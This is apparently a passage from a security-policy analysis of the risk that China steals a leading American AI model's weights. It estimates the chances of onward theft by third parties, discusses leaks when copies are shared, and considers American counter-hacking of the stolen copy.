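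Retaliation would be a more serious threat if American leaders said in advance that they would treat the theft of a leading model differently from ordinary spying. Such a warning could deter some attempts, but a company would be unwise to rely on it instead of protecting its weights.

### What Chinese defences change after a theft

China's defences matter more once it has a stolen model, because someone else might steal the copy. Russia, North Korea or a criminal group could find a Chinese office easier to break into than an American laboratory. The table gives the yearly chance that both thefts happen, for different chances that a third party steals China's copy.

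| Chance of success per attempt on the American company | Yearly chance that China steals the weights | Both thefts, if the copy has a 30% chance of being stolen | Both thefts, if the copy has a 10% chance of being stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 12% | 4% |
| 2% | 10% | 3% | 1% |

Better Chinese defences would cut the risk of a second theft from 12% to 4%. Better protection at the American company would cut it to 3% and also make the original theft much less likely. The United States therefore has some interest in China keeping a stolen model safe from others, but a far stronger interest in preventing the model from being stolen in the first place.

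The chance that a stolen model would leak from a Chinese holder depends on who holds it. Leaks from city police and contractors are weak evidence about the security of a classified MSS or PLA network, where a stolen model would probably go first. The risk would grow if the state shared the model. If ten companies each had a copy, and each copy had an independent 5% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40%. Beijing would have to choose between using the model widely and keeping it to itself, and weak defences would make that choice harder.

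Weak Chinese defences would also help the United States respond to the theft of a model. American hackers inside the right network might discover the stolen copy, and the developer could then look for the way the thieves got in and close it before they took the next model. American hackers might also sabotage the computers running the stolen model. This would probably only delay its use, because the thieves could keep a spare copy on a disconnected drive and run it on other machines.
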